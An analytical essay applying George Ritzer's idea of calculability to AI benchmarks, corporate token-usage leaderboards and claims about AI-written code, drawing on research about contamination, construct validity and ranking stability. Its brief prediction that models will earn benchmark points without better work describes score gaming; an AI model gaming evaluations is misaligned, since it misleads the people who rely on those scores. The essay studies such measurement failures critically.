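# Quantity in Place of Quality: Ritzer's Calculability and the Scoring of AI Systems and Their Evaluators

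## Ritzer's claim about quantity, quality and speed

The American sociologist George Ritzer uses the term McDonaldization for the process by which the principles of the fast-food restaurant come to govern more and more of society. One of those principles is calculability, which means emphasizing what people can count and treating quantity as a substitute for quality. A burger chain advertises how many burgers it has sold but says much less about how good they are, and a university sorts its students by grade average. Ritzer complains that numbers replace people's judgement and are often a poor substitute for it.

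The companies that build AI systems also run each new system through fixed sets of tasks, report the scores, and invite buyers to treat a higher score as a sign of a better system. Asking whether this repeats the fast-food pattern, either for the systems or for the people who evaluate them, takes Ritzer's idea of calculability well beyond the restaurants, universities and workplaces it was meant to describe. *McDonaldization and Artificial Intelligence*, by Ritzer, Ryan and colleagues, addressed AI in 2024, four decades after the original claim. That claim differs slightly from the version most students meet in a textbook, and the difference matters a good deal when the idea is applied to AI.

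### From the government office to the burger counter

Ritzer taught at the University of Maryland and wrote on sociological theory, consumption and globalization. His McDonald's idea first appeared in a 1983 journal article and became a book ten years later. The book reached its eleventh edition in 2026, with J. Michael Ryan, a former student, as co-author. Ryan told Prosser (2026), in *Ritzer’s Reach*, that teachers now assign the book less often because sociologists have come to treat its main idea as foundational. Thesis Eleven's issue in Ritzer's honour, *Celebrating George Ritzer* (2025), is mostly tribute, and Ritzer remarks in it that the contributors kept their criticisms muted. One contributor, Dennis Hayes, objects that Ritzer's account of the factory-like university leaves out a "therapeutic turn" in higher education and so cannot explain why so little has changed. The idea's high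 standing rests on how many people have found it useful, which is not a test of the idea.

Ritzer built on the work of Max Weber, a German sociologist of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Weber described a long historical process in the West that he called rationalization, in which people abandon traditional ways of doing things, look for the most efficient means to a given end, and set up formal rules and controls to make everyone use those means. His model case was the bureaucracy. Keel, in *The McDonaldization of Society*, a set of lecture notes on Ritzer, lists its features as a hierarchy of authority, a settled division of labour, written rules, impersonality and a concern for technical competence. Ritzer (1983), in *The McDonaldization of Society*, kept Weber's account of the process but argued that the fast-food restaurant now showed better than the government office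 where rationalization was heading.

In that article, Ritzer divides rationality into five dimensions. Efficiency is the search for the best means to an end, and predictability is the assurance that a product will be the same in every town and every week. The third dimension is calculability, the fourth is the substitution of nonhuman for human technology, and the fifth is control over uncertainty, especially the uncertainty that other people cause. Later versions combine the last two, so the tenth edition of *The McDonaldization of Society* (Ritzer, 2021) has four: efficiency, calculability, predictability and control. Calculability comes third in the 1983 article, but Ritzer calls it "truly central, if not the central, component" of a rationalizing society.

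### Counting in place of judging

Ritzer's 1983 argument starts from the difficulty of evaluating quality. He asks how anyone would assess the quality of a hamburger, a physician or a student. His answer is that people in a rational society increasingly don't try to judge quality directly, and instead devise countable measures to use as "surrogates for quality". Ritzer thought the computer had a lot to do with this. In his view, the urge to quantify had helped drive the computer's development, and computers then made it easy to turn nearly everything into numbers.

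His favourite example is McDonald's, which puts far more effort into telling the public how many billions of hamburgers it has sold than into telling it about their quality. Ritzer points out that the company advertises size in the name of its best-known product, which is the "Big Mac" and not the "Good Mac".

Ritzer's university examples are more elaborate. Professors have less and less contact with their students, so they make little real effort to find out what the students know, and the grade average becomes the sole measure of most students' quality. Entrance examinations likewise reduce applicants to a few scores and percentiles. Administrators find teaching hard to assess, so they poll the students, average the ratings, and compare the averages to decide who teaches well. Each rating began as a student's qualitative judgement, as Ritzer notes, but everyone has conveniently forgotten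 this by the time administrators see the averages. The averages are also biased, since an easy teacher in an undemanding course may get high ratings, while a rigorous teacher of a difficult subject is likely to get low ones.

Ritzer puts the burger sign and the grade average under one heading, but the sign draws attention away from how good a burger is, while a grade average is meant to measure something about a student and presumably does so to some extent. The average becomes a problem when people treat it as all they wanted to know. AI scores, whatever their faults, are much closer to the grade average, because a company that reports the share of mathematics problems its system solved is at least describing the system's work. The burger sign is more like an AI company's boast about how many people use its product.

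Smaller quantities can also count as better. In a 1994 definition that Keel quotes, Ritzer writes that people come to equate quality with certain quantities of things, "usually (but not always)" large ones. The main exception is time. In *Una introducción a la McDonaldización*, the Spanish text of the introduction to the book's 2004 edition, Ritzer says that in McDonaldized systems a large amount of something, or its rapid delivery, signifies that it must be good. Domino's promised a pizza within half an hour or the customer ate free. Pizza Hut made a similar promise for five minutes, and LensCrafters offered spectacles in an hour. The pizza chains' promises covered only speed, so a bad pizza that arrived on time would still have met them.

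### Why the workers attend to speed

Ritzer's claim applies to workers as well as customers, and on workers the usual summary differs from his own text. LibreTexts' *The “McDonaldization” of Society*, an open online textbook, gives the usual version, in which workers "are judged by how fast they accomplish tasks instead of the quality" of what they do. In this version, a manager could judge workers by speed or by quality and chooses the wrong one.

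The 2004 introduction makes a narrower claim. Ritzer says that workers in McDonaldized systems tend to put the quantitative side of their jobs ahead of the qualitative side, but he gives a reason that the textbook drops. The quality of the work "se permite que varíe poco" (is allowed to vary little), so workers concentrate on how fast they can do their tasks. He doesn't mean this as praise, and adds straight away that these workers have to do a great deal, quickly, for low pay. Ritzer is describing where workers put their attention, while the textbook sentence is about how managers judge. More importantly, in Ritzer's version somebody has settled the quality beforehand, so workers can affect only the speed, and nobody has chosen speed over quality.

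Ritzer's passages on predictability and control imply that the restaurant chain settles the quality of its food in advance. The restaurant offers a short menu and buys uniform ingredients. The 1983 article describes drink dispensers that shut themselves off when the cup is full, buzzers that sound when the fries are done, and cash registers with the prices already in them. The 2004 introduction extends the point to Morton's, an expensive steakhouse chain, where the kitchens work from a binder of exact recipes for 500 dishes, sauces and garnishes, with colour pictures of how the dishes should look. Managers and inspectors check that workers comply. Some variation remains, because a worker who ignores the rules may leave off the pickles or the special sauce, and a distracted one may put too few fries in the box. Ritzer gives such lapses as a reason the chains keep replacing people with machines.

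Ritzer's argument implies that speed is a tolerable measure of work only where standardization has already fixed the quality, though he does not state this as a condition.

Suppose one cook makes 60 burgers an hour and another makes 50. If the equipment guarantees that every burger comes out the same, the first cook is more productive, and a manager can compare the two by count alone. But suppose there is no such guarantee, and 15 of the first cook's burgers are undercooked, compared with 2 of the second's. The first cook has then made 45 edible burgers and the second 48, so a manager who looks only at the total count would wrongly rank the first cook higher.

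Nobody in this example has cheated, and the ranking comes out backwards even if neither cook knows that the manager is counting. If they do know, a cook whose standing depends on the hourly total also has a reason to take burgers off the grill early. The first fault concerns what the manager learns from the number, and the second concerns how being counted affects the cook's behavior. They can occur separately, and they need separate evidence. The distinction matters for AI systems because they may or may not respond to a score in anything like the way a cook does.

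Ritzer's own cases mostly fit the condition. Lectures are less standardized than McDonald's fries, and the summed ratings of teachers go wrong as expected, by rewarding undemanding courses. General Motors fits less well. The 1983 article describes how the company reduced each division's performance to a few bottom-line numbers and so controlled results without meddling in the daily work. Head office had not standardized how the divisions worked, yet Ritzer reports the common view that this system was a major reason for the company's past success. The likely explanation is that profit is close to what the owners of a car company want. A count can apparently be useful either because something else has fixed the quality or because the count is close to the goal. In principle, AI scores could also be useful for the second reason.

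Some workplace evidence points the same way. *A Numbers Game*, a 2020 article by Ranganathan and Benson in the *American Sociological Review*, examines how workers' productivity changes when an employer starts to quantify their work. Quality Digest describes what appears to be the same research, in which a researcher spent months inside a factory and then analysed several years of its data. Quantifying work raised productivity on simple tasks and lowered it on complex ones. The explanation offered for the rise is that people doing simple work tend to treat the count as a private game, competing against themselves even with no reward for winning or punishment for losing. The result is evidence against the idea that counting affects all work in the same way. It does not test the condition directly, because the outcome was productivity and "simple" does not mean "of fixed quality", although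 simple tasks probably leave the least room for quality to vary.

Quality can also be fixed without being high. Ritzer says in the 2004 introduction that the next Egg McMuffin will be neither disgusting nor exceptionally delicious. This partly reconciles the book with his harsher 1983 article, where he wrote that what matters in many settings is the number of customers, the speed of handling them and the profit: "Quality is secondary, if indeed there is any concern at all for it." A chain can strictly enforce a standard for its product and have no interest in raising it. Fixed quality then makes it fair to rank the chain's cooks by speed, but the ranking doesn't show whether the standard is any good, and a diner may still be right to complain about the food.

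### Rational systems that are not reasonable

Ritzer calls his wider criticism of rational systems the irrationality of rationality. In the 1983 article, the term partly covers any harm that these systems do, but it also has a more specific meaning, that a system designed to be efficient or predictable produces the reverse. Bureaucracies, for example, are meant to make administration efficient but generate red tape. Ritzer suggests that a focus on the countable features of nuclear weapons during the arms race may have made the outbreak of nuclear war less predictable. Keel gives the everyday example of a drive-through queue that takes longer than parking and walking in.

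Ritzer discusses a related mechanism under efficiency, the "displacement of goals", in which a means becomes an end. For example, an official follows the rules so faithfully that the organization fails to achieve what the rules were for. The same can happen with surrogates. A university adopts student ratings to find its good teachers, and after a while it comes to define a good teacher as one with high ratings.

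Ritzer worried most about the effect on people. Rational systems, he wrote, "are not reasonable systems", because they reduce those who work in them or depend on them to acting like robots. He thought a return to a less rational form of society was both impossible and undesirable, and instead asked for more control over rationalization and for efforts to soften its effects. The 2004 introduction also grants that quantification helps consumers compare competing products. A Ritzer-style objection to AI developers' use of counts therefore has to identify both a quality that the count misses and a harm that results.

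### The vocabulary of AI evaluation

None of the terms that follow is Ritzer's, though most of them have a counterpart in the kitchen.

People use benchmarks to compare AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics problems with one point for each correct final answer.

A score is the number that the rule gives for one system on one benchmark, very often the percentage of tasks the system got right. The score need not depend on speed.

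A throughput metric measures how much a worker or system does, in total or per unit of time or money. Examples include burgers per hour and the number of software tasks that an AI system completes per dollar.

A quality gate is a check that an item must pass before anyone counts it. If the manager in the example had thrown out the undercooked burgers before counting, the second cook would have had the higher count, 48 to 45.

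A training reward is a number that developers use during training to make the behaviour that received it more likely. A benchmark score, by contrast, can leave the system unchanged.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or processes optimise for it. If a university paid its professors according to their student ratings, some would presumably make their courses easier, and a high rating would then be weaker evidence of good teaching.

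## The case that AI benchmarks repeat the fast-food pattern

The nearest thing to an AI benchmark in Ritzer's book is a passage about university exams. In the 1996 edition, he describes how universities repeatedly reduced the work of examining students. Professors once questioned students one at a time, which may have been a good way to find out what they knew but took a lot of labour. Essay exams were quicker, but someone still had to read them. Professors could give multiple-choice exams to a graduate assistant to grade, and later to a computer, but they still had to write the questions and change some every semester because new students were likely to get hold of the old papers. Textbook publishers then supplied free question banks, first in books and later on disk, and a professor could end up having very little to do with the exam.

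Ritzer uses this story to illustrate efficiency, not calculability. Each step saves the grader effort, and the university ends up with a number, though nobody in the story decides that a multiple-choice score is the best account of what a student knows. Ritzer does grant that the format limits the effect of the grader's subjective views.

Multiple-choice benchmarks, which developers once relied on heavily to rank language models (AI systems that produce text), have the same attraction. The model picks one of several answers and a program compares the pick with a key, so a company can mark thousands of answers without anyone reading them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies that criticize benchmarks, notes that developers regard benchmarks as cheap and quick, and may run them throughout a model's development to check its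 progress often.

AI benchmarks even have a counterpart to the leaked exam paper. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and if that text includes benchmark questions, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Researchers call this data contamination. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the easy problems posted later. Today's models are much better at programming than GPT-4, but the test shows how much better a model can do when it remembers the answers than when it has to solve the problems. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of 30 models, only 9 of which came with a report on how far their training data overlapped with the tests.

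The comparison fails in one respect. A professor with 300 students can't talk to each of them for an hour, but anyone at an AI company can talk to the model for as long as they like, so developers who judge a model by its score alone do so by choice.

### What Ritzer and Ryan have said about AI

In their 2024 interview, Ritzer and colleagues discuss AI mainly as a matter of control. Ritzer points out that the tenth edition of his book mentions AI only once. He now sees it as the latest nonhuman technology to control and replace people, though it increasingly controls how they think, whereas older technologies controlled what they did. He also finds AI more insidious than earlier machines because it is largely invisible. People can see a robot and object to it, but few understand that AI is running it.

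Ryan says that AI represents "all aspects of McDonaldization" and lists calculability among them, but gives no example of it. He mainly worries that people will rely on inaccurate AI output until they take it for the truth. He contrasts AI output, which is often private, with Wikipedia articles, which anyone can check. Later he repeats Ritzer's complaint about course ratings and grade averages, and adds citation counts.

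In the interview, Ritzer and Ryan support the idea that AI belongs somewhere in the theory of McDonaldization, but neither discusses benchmarks or any other way developers test their systems. So the interview can't be cited as their support for the idea that benchmark scores are a case of calculability.

Visanich and Ryan (2025), in *The AI-ization of society and cultural management through a McDonaldization lens*, go further than the interview. Their essay grew out of a dialogue with Ritzer, and they use "AI-ization" for the process by which AI transforms work and everyday life. They argue that AI both mirrors and speeds up the tendencies Ritzer described, particularly in the cultural sector, where they expect more uniform work and less room for human judgement. Their argument concerns what AI does to the institutions that adopt it, whereas benchmarks are a way for people to quantify the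 AI system itself.

### Critics who did without Ritzer

People who study AI evaluation have made most of the missing argument without drawing on Ritzer. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are an odd assortment (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and her colleagues thought that benchmarks claiming to measure general ability made much the same mistake.

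Their two main examples were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose creators presented it as a general test of language understanding. GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues and received 30 proposals. They dropped some for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complex formats, or too little room for systems to improve, and kept eight or nine. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". People still drew large conclusions from the scores. When a Microsoft system beat the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

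This is a problem of construct validity, which means how well a test represents the thing it is supposed to measure. Averaging scores across tasks makes it worse. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. Suppose one system gets 99% on irises and 81% on mushrooms, and another gets the reverse. Both average 90%, so a leaderboard would show a tie, even though the first system's mistakes on mushrooms could kill someone and the second might be accurate enough to rely on.

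Raji and colleagues don't reject benchmarks altogether. They describe how researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared tests in the 1980s, with sponsorship from the American defence research agency DARPA, partly because the field had a reputation for impressive theories that didn't work. The tests let researchers check their experimental results every hour instead of updating them about twice a year. The tasks were narrow and practical, and a better score generally reflected real improvement. In their account, the trouble began when people applied the same method to "understanding" in general. Nobody ranks leading models by GLUE any more, but the objection applies equally to any newer test whose makers claim more for it than its tasks can support.

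Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collect many more complaints. One study they cite found that an image classifier that seemed very accurate at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Another study compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI, and found none for the tasks they most urgently wanted it to do. A third found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

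The review also explains why such faults persist. Companies use scores to attract customers and investors, and researchers find it easier to publish a new record than a careful account of where a model fails. Regulators have also started to rely on benchmarks, which are among the criteria the European Union's AI Act uses to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. This use of scores resembles the use of student ratings that Ritzer complained about.

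Eriksson and colleagues reviewed a hundred critical studies of benchmarks. They started from well-cited critiques, followed the citations in both directions, and kept only work that was mainly about what is wrong with benchmarks. Their review is good evidence of the ways a benchmark can fail, but it can't show how often benchmarks fail, because they didn't set out to collect the ones that work.

### What the view predicts

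The strongest form of the argument is that the quality of an AI system's work is hard to judge, so developers substitute something a machine can count. They use this measure constantly because it is cheap to produce, and they feature it in advertisements and leaderboards because it is a single number. Competition then rewards whoever raises that number. A burger chain's recipes and equipment can keep quality constant while its workers speed up, but nothing comparable keeps the quality of an AI system's answers constant.

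If this is right, four things should follow.

1. Developers and buyers will score AI systems on speed or volume, such as tasks per hour or lines of code, and treat more as better.
2. Scores will rise faster than quality does, when people who have no stake in the benchmark judge the quality independently.
3. What is scored will adapt to the count. Models, or the developers who train them, will find ways to earn points without doing better work.
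4. Evaluators will themselves be judged by speed. The people who rate AI output will have quotas or timers, and will attend to those.

The first and fourth predictions are particular to Ritzer. The second and third also follow from Goodhart's law, so if only those two hold, AI evaluation has a measurement problem but not one that is especially characteristic of fast food. The predictions can also fail separately. For example, a benchmark might ignore speed and still reward a model for remembering the answers.

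### Ranking engineers by the token

The clearest recent example of calculability at AI companies comes from early 2026, when several large technology firms were ranking their own employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that a token is about four characters and that a prompt of a sentence or two takes about 30 tokens. People soon began to call using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing".

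A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked the token usage of more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250, and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Together, the employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. According to Munis, the top user accounted for 281 billion tokens, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

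Some of this was presumably useful work. But Meta engineers told Gergely of *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that many of their colleagues were running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) for little or no result. One blamed some service outages on what looked like careless AI-written code. Gergely's most detailed account comes from a fairly new engineer at Microsoft, who admitted inflating their usage numbers for fear of appearing to use too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, although this took ten times longer than reading it. They also had the AI build prototypes of features nobody intended to use, and gave it jobs that it failed at and that were quicker to do by hand.

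At Salesforce, a widget on employees' computers showed what they had spent on AI tools and the minimum the company expected, which one week was $100 for one tool and $70 for another. Employees could also look up what their colleagues were spending. According to Gergely, many of them worked out the average and used enough tokens to end up slightly above it. They were trying to blend in rather than win, but the measurement still distorted their work.

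Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and started tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* describes employees who gave agents needless jobs to raise their totals. Amazon had told staff that the figures wouldn't count in performance evaluations, but several believed managers were looking at them anyway. They may have been right, since one employee told 404 Media, a technology news site, of cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes an employee who automated prompts unrelated to the job and said that "maximizing the throughput was the most fun I've had at work". This sounds much like the private game that Ranganathan and Benson's factory workers made of their counts, although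 those counts measured actual production.

Tokens are a worse measure of work than burgers per hour, because a burger count at least measures output. Counting tokens is more like ranking cooks by how much gas they burn, which would go up if they left the grill on with nothing cooking.

Accounts differ on why Meta's leaderboard came down two days after the news site The Information reported on it. The notice on the page cited the sharing of the leaderboard's data outside the company, and Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) says Meta was concerned about rewarding consumption instead of meaningful impact. Gergely suspects that the company had noticed the waste.

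Amazon's case is clearer. It shut down its leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the leaderboard had begun with good intentions but inflated use had cost the company money. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he told them. Amazon replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", meant to measure how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The word "meaningful" suggests that Amazon is at least trying to screen for quality.

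Other firms also retreated. LeadDev quotes an email in which a Microsoft executive told staff that tokenmaxxing was not the goal. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organization measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% said this was a poor way to gauge its value. Many organizations must therefore be using a measure that their own staff consider poor.

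The evidence on gaming comes mostly from a few unnamed employees, and it doesn't show how much of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was waste. But it's hard to doubt that some staff inflated the count, since Amazon's own management said so.

### Counting the code

AI companies also report how much code their models write. The French trade publication LeMagIT based its headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "Claude now writes 90% of its own code," on documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives two figures from an amended version of the filing: Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

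Both are measures of volume, which Anthropic has acknowledged can mislead. Its June 2026 paper, *When AI builds itself*, reported that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but added that lines of code measure "quantity over quality" and that the figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, from the same paper, that 130 of the company's research staff gave a median estimate of getting about four times as much done. That is half the figure for lines of code, though it is a guess by people judging their own work.

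The jump from 8 times to 45 times is odd. If both figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, but they may well measure different things. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an earlier post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, shows how much the definition can matter. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines Anthropic was merging into its code at the time, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. Claude's share has risen a great deal since then, but readers still need to know which code is counted.

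Anthropic's caveat makes this a weaker case of calculability than the token leaderboards, because a company that warns against reading quality into its number hasn't confused quantity with quality. But the warning is easily lost when others repeat the number. 金融界, whose readers are investors, repeats the figure of 45 without mentioning quality.

### Adoption, and who was being ranked

Defenders of the token counts reply that the counts were never supposed to measure quality. Companies had bought powerful new tools and wanted people to try them, and a token count shows roughly who is doing so. Amazon's official explanation for closing KiroRank was that it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, but that if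 you tell them they will succeed by using more of something, "of course they'll use it more". Ankit Jain, a company founder interviewed by LeadDev, thinks that the measure was fine for getting people started but that using it to manage performance was a mistake.

Shopify's experience supports this reply. The company built a token leaderboard in 2025, and Gergely thinks it worked well. Its head of engineering used the leaderboard to find the heaviest users and then looked at what they were doing, so anyone using tokens for show risked an embarrassing conversation. The company also cut off access when someone's spending spiked, which caught runaway agents, and it later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

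The reply holds for a company that only wants to know whether people have tried a tool. Such a company isn't using tokens as a surrogate for quality, so Ritzer's complaint doesn't apply to it. But gaming makes tokens an unreliable measure of adoption too. The Microsoft engineer who asked for prototypes and threw them away looked like an enthusiastic adopter on the dashboard. And some executives did see tokens as a sign of good work. Munis reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of them.

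The more serious limitation for an argument about benchmarks is that these leaderboards ranked employees, not AI models. The employees knew their tokens were being counted, worried about what their managers would think, and changed what they did. The models were equipment, like the grill in a fast-food kitchen. The token leaderboards show that companies at the centre of the AI industry can treat quantity as quality when they manage people, but they support the third prediction only by analogy, because whether a model adapts to a benchmark depends on how its developers use the score.

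## The case that a count can measure quality

Ritzer concedes that quantification helps consumers compare competing products, which he lists among twelve advantages of McDonaldization in the 2004 introduction. He also grants there that products have become more uniform in quality and that at least some people now get better products than they used to.

In the same introduction, Ritzer mentions a useful count, though only to show how famous McDonald's is. *The Economist* publishes a yearly Big Mac Index, which compares the price of a Big Mac in different countries. In 2003 the burger cost an average of $2.71 in the United States, $1.20 in China and $4.42 in Switzerland. Ritzer accepts that such figures show, at least roughly, where living is expensive and which currencies are cheap. The index works because a Big Mac is much the same everywhere. Comparing the price of "lunch" would be far less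 informative, because the lunches would differ.

People who defend AI benchmarks hope that a fixed set of tasks can do something similar. If every model answers the same questions under the same scoring rule, a difference in score should reflect a difference between the models.

### What Hardt concedes

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, has made a scientific case for benchmarks, though he agrees with nearly everything their critics say. In an essay for the institute, he lists their complaints and writes that "all of this is true." Fixed tests narrow research. Competition invites gaming, as Goodhart's law predicts, and researchers end up building models that exploit quirks in the data. Scores are especially misleading when used to compare machines with humans, and good results often fail to carry over to the real world. He adds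 that large datasets reinforce social biases and depend on marginalized workers who see little of the profit.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they broke the rules of statistics, under which a test is most trustworthy when nobody building a model has seen it. Machine learning researchers put their test questions on the internet and spent years adjusting their models to score better. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Competition over ImageNet, a much larger picture benchmark, was still at the centre of the advances in image recognition in the 2010s, although by textbook standards all this reuse should have made the scores worthless.

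Progress is fairly weak evidence, since the field might have advanced as quickly by some other route, and Hardt himself calls it an observation made in hindsight. His better argument is that benchmarks are good for ranking models, while the absolute scores they produce, such as 83% of pictures labelled correctly, are fragile.

### Rebuilding the test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then ran about a decade's worth of models on 10,000 of the new pictures.

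On the new tests, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The model that had led on ImageNet dropped from 83% to 72%. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the old leader slipped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first. AlexNet, the model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both tests.

Goodhart's law offers an obvious explanation for the fall, which is that researchers had fitted their models to the old pictures. If that were right, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of fitting. In fact they tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the relationship was approximately

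new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A model that scored 70% on the old test would therefore get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get about 68.6%, so the ten-point lead grows to 11.1 points. On CIFAR-10, leads grew much more, by a factor of 1.69. Chance can't account for the overall fall either, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder, and found that they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of them.

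This is evidence against the prediction that scores will rise faster than quality, at least for image recognition in the 2010s. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on a test that nobody had been able to prepare for. But both tests measure how well a model labels photographs, so the results don't address the objection from Raji and her colleagues that people read far too much into that skill.

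Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, ran a much harsher test. They built a dataset on the scale of ImageNet, with a thousand classes of a thousand pictures each, but otherwise made it as different as they could. They left out every ImageNet class and had software match pictures to classes from the captions, with no human check. They then trained six well-known model designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. The best got only about 50% right, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative margins.

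Salaudeen and Hardt knew what order to expect, so they limited in advance how much they could tune each design. Six designs is still a small sample, and they span a decade of large improvements, so it would have been surprising if AlexNet had won. But the result is good evidence that the later designs were good at more than ImageNet.

Scores can fall sharply while the ranking stays the same. If someone replaces a fifth of the answers in an exam's key with random ones, every student's mark falls and the best student looks mediocre. That student should still come first if the exam is long enough.

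Rankings can be fragile too. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, which drew 160 entries. The best prediction of school grades scored 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When analysts redrew the sample of teenagers used for testing, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time. Presumably a ranking carries over to a new sample only when the gaps between models are large compared with the chance variation between samples.

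### The student who crammed

Hardt thinks language models have weakened his case. The models in the ImageNet contests were trained on the same pictures, but each language model is trained on whatever its developer has collected, and outsiders rarely know what that includes. One model may have been trained on far more material resembling the test than another.

This can happen even if the questions don't leak. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe the growing practice of training models on material relevant to a benchmark's tasks. They don't regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons unreliable. Hardt likens the problem to choosing between two students when the weaker one has crammed for the exam.

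Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about three-quarters of the time. Even between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau was only 0.55.

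Zhang and his co-authors then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks ranked about seven in eight pairs of models in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment* reports a similar improvement on those two mathematics benchmarks.

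Unlike the earlier procedure, the method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) works for benchmarks that don't come with separate training questions.

The 61 models were fairly small and available for anyone to download, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Equal preparation also changes what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues say the ranking then shows potential, meaning how good a model can become with further training. That is useful to a company that plans to train a model for its own purposes. Someone who will use a chatbot without further training needs the unadjusted ranking, on which the benchmarks often disagree.

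Leaderboards that combine many benchmarks have a further weakness. Hardt points out that adding a few weak models to a popular leaderboard can change the order of the strongest ones, much as a minor candidate can change who wins an election.

### From a score to an ability

A perfectly stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. Bathroom scales will put a group of people in the same order every morning, but that order doesn't rank their health. This is the problem of construct validity again, and researchers have recently tried to specify what would solve it.

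In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They describe a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand for some ability. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the scoring method checks the final answer against a key. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

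Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so a rival that scores 83% could easily be ahead by luck.

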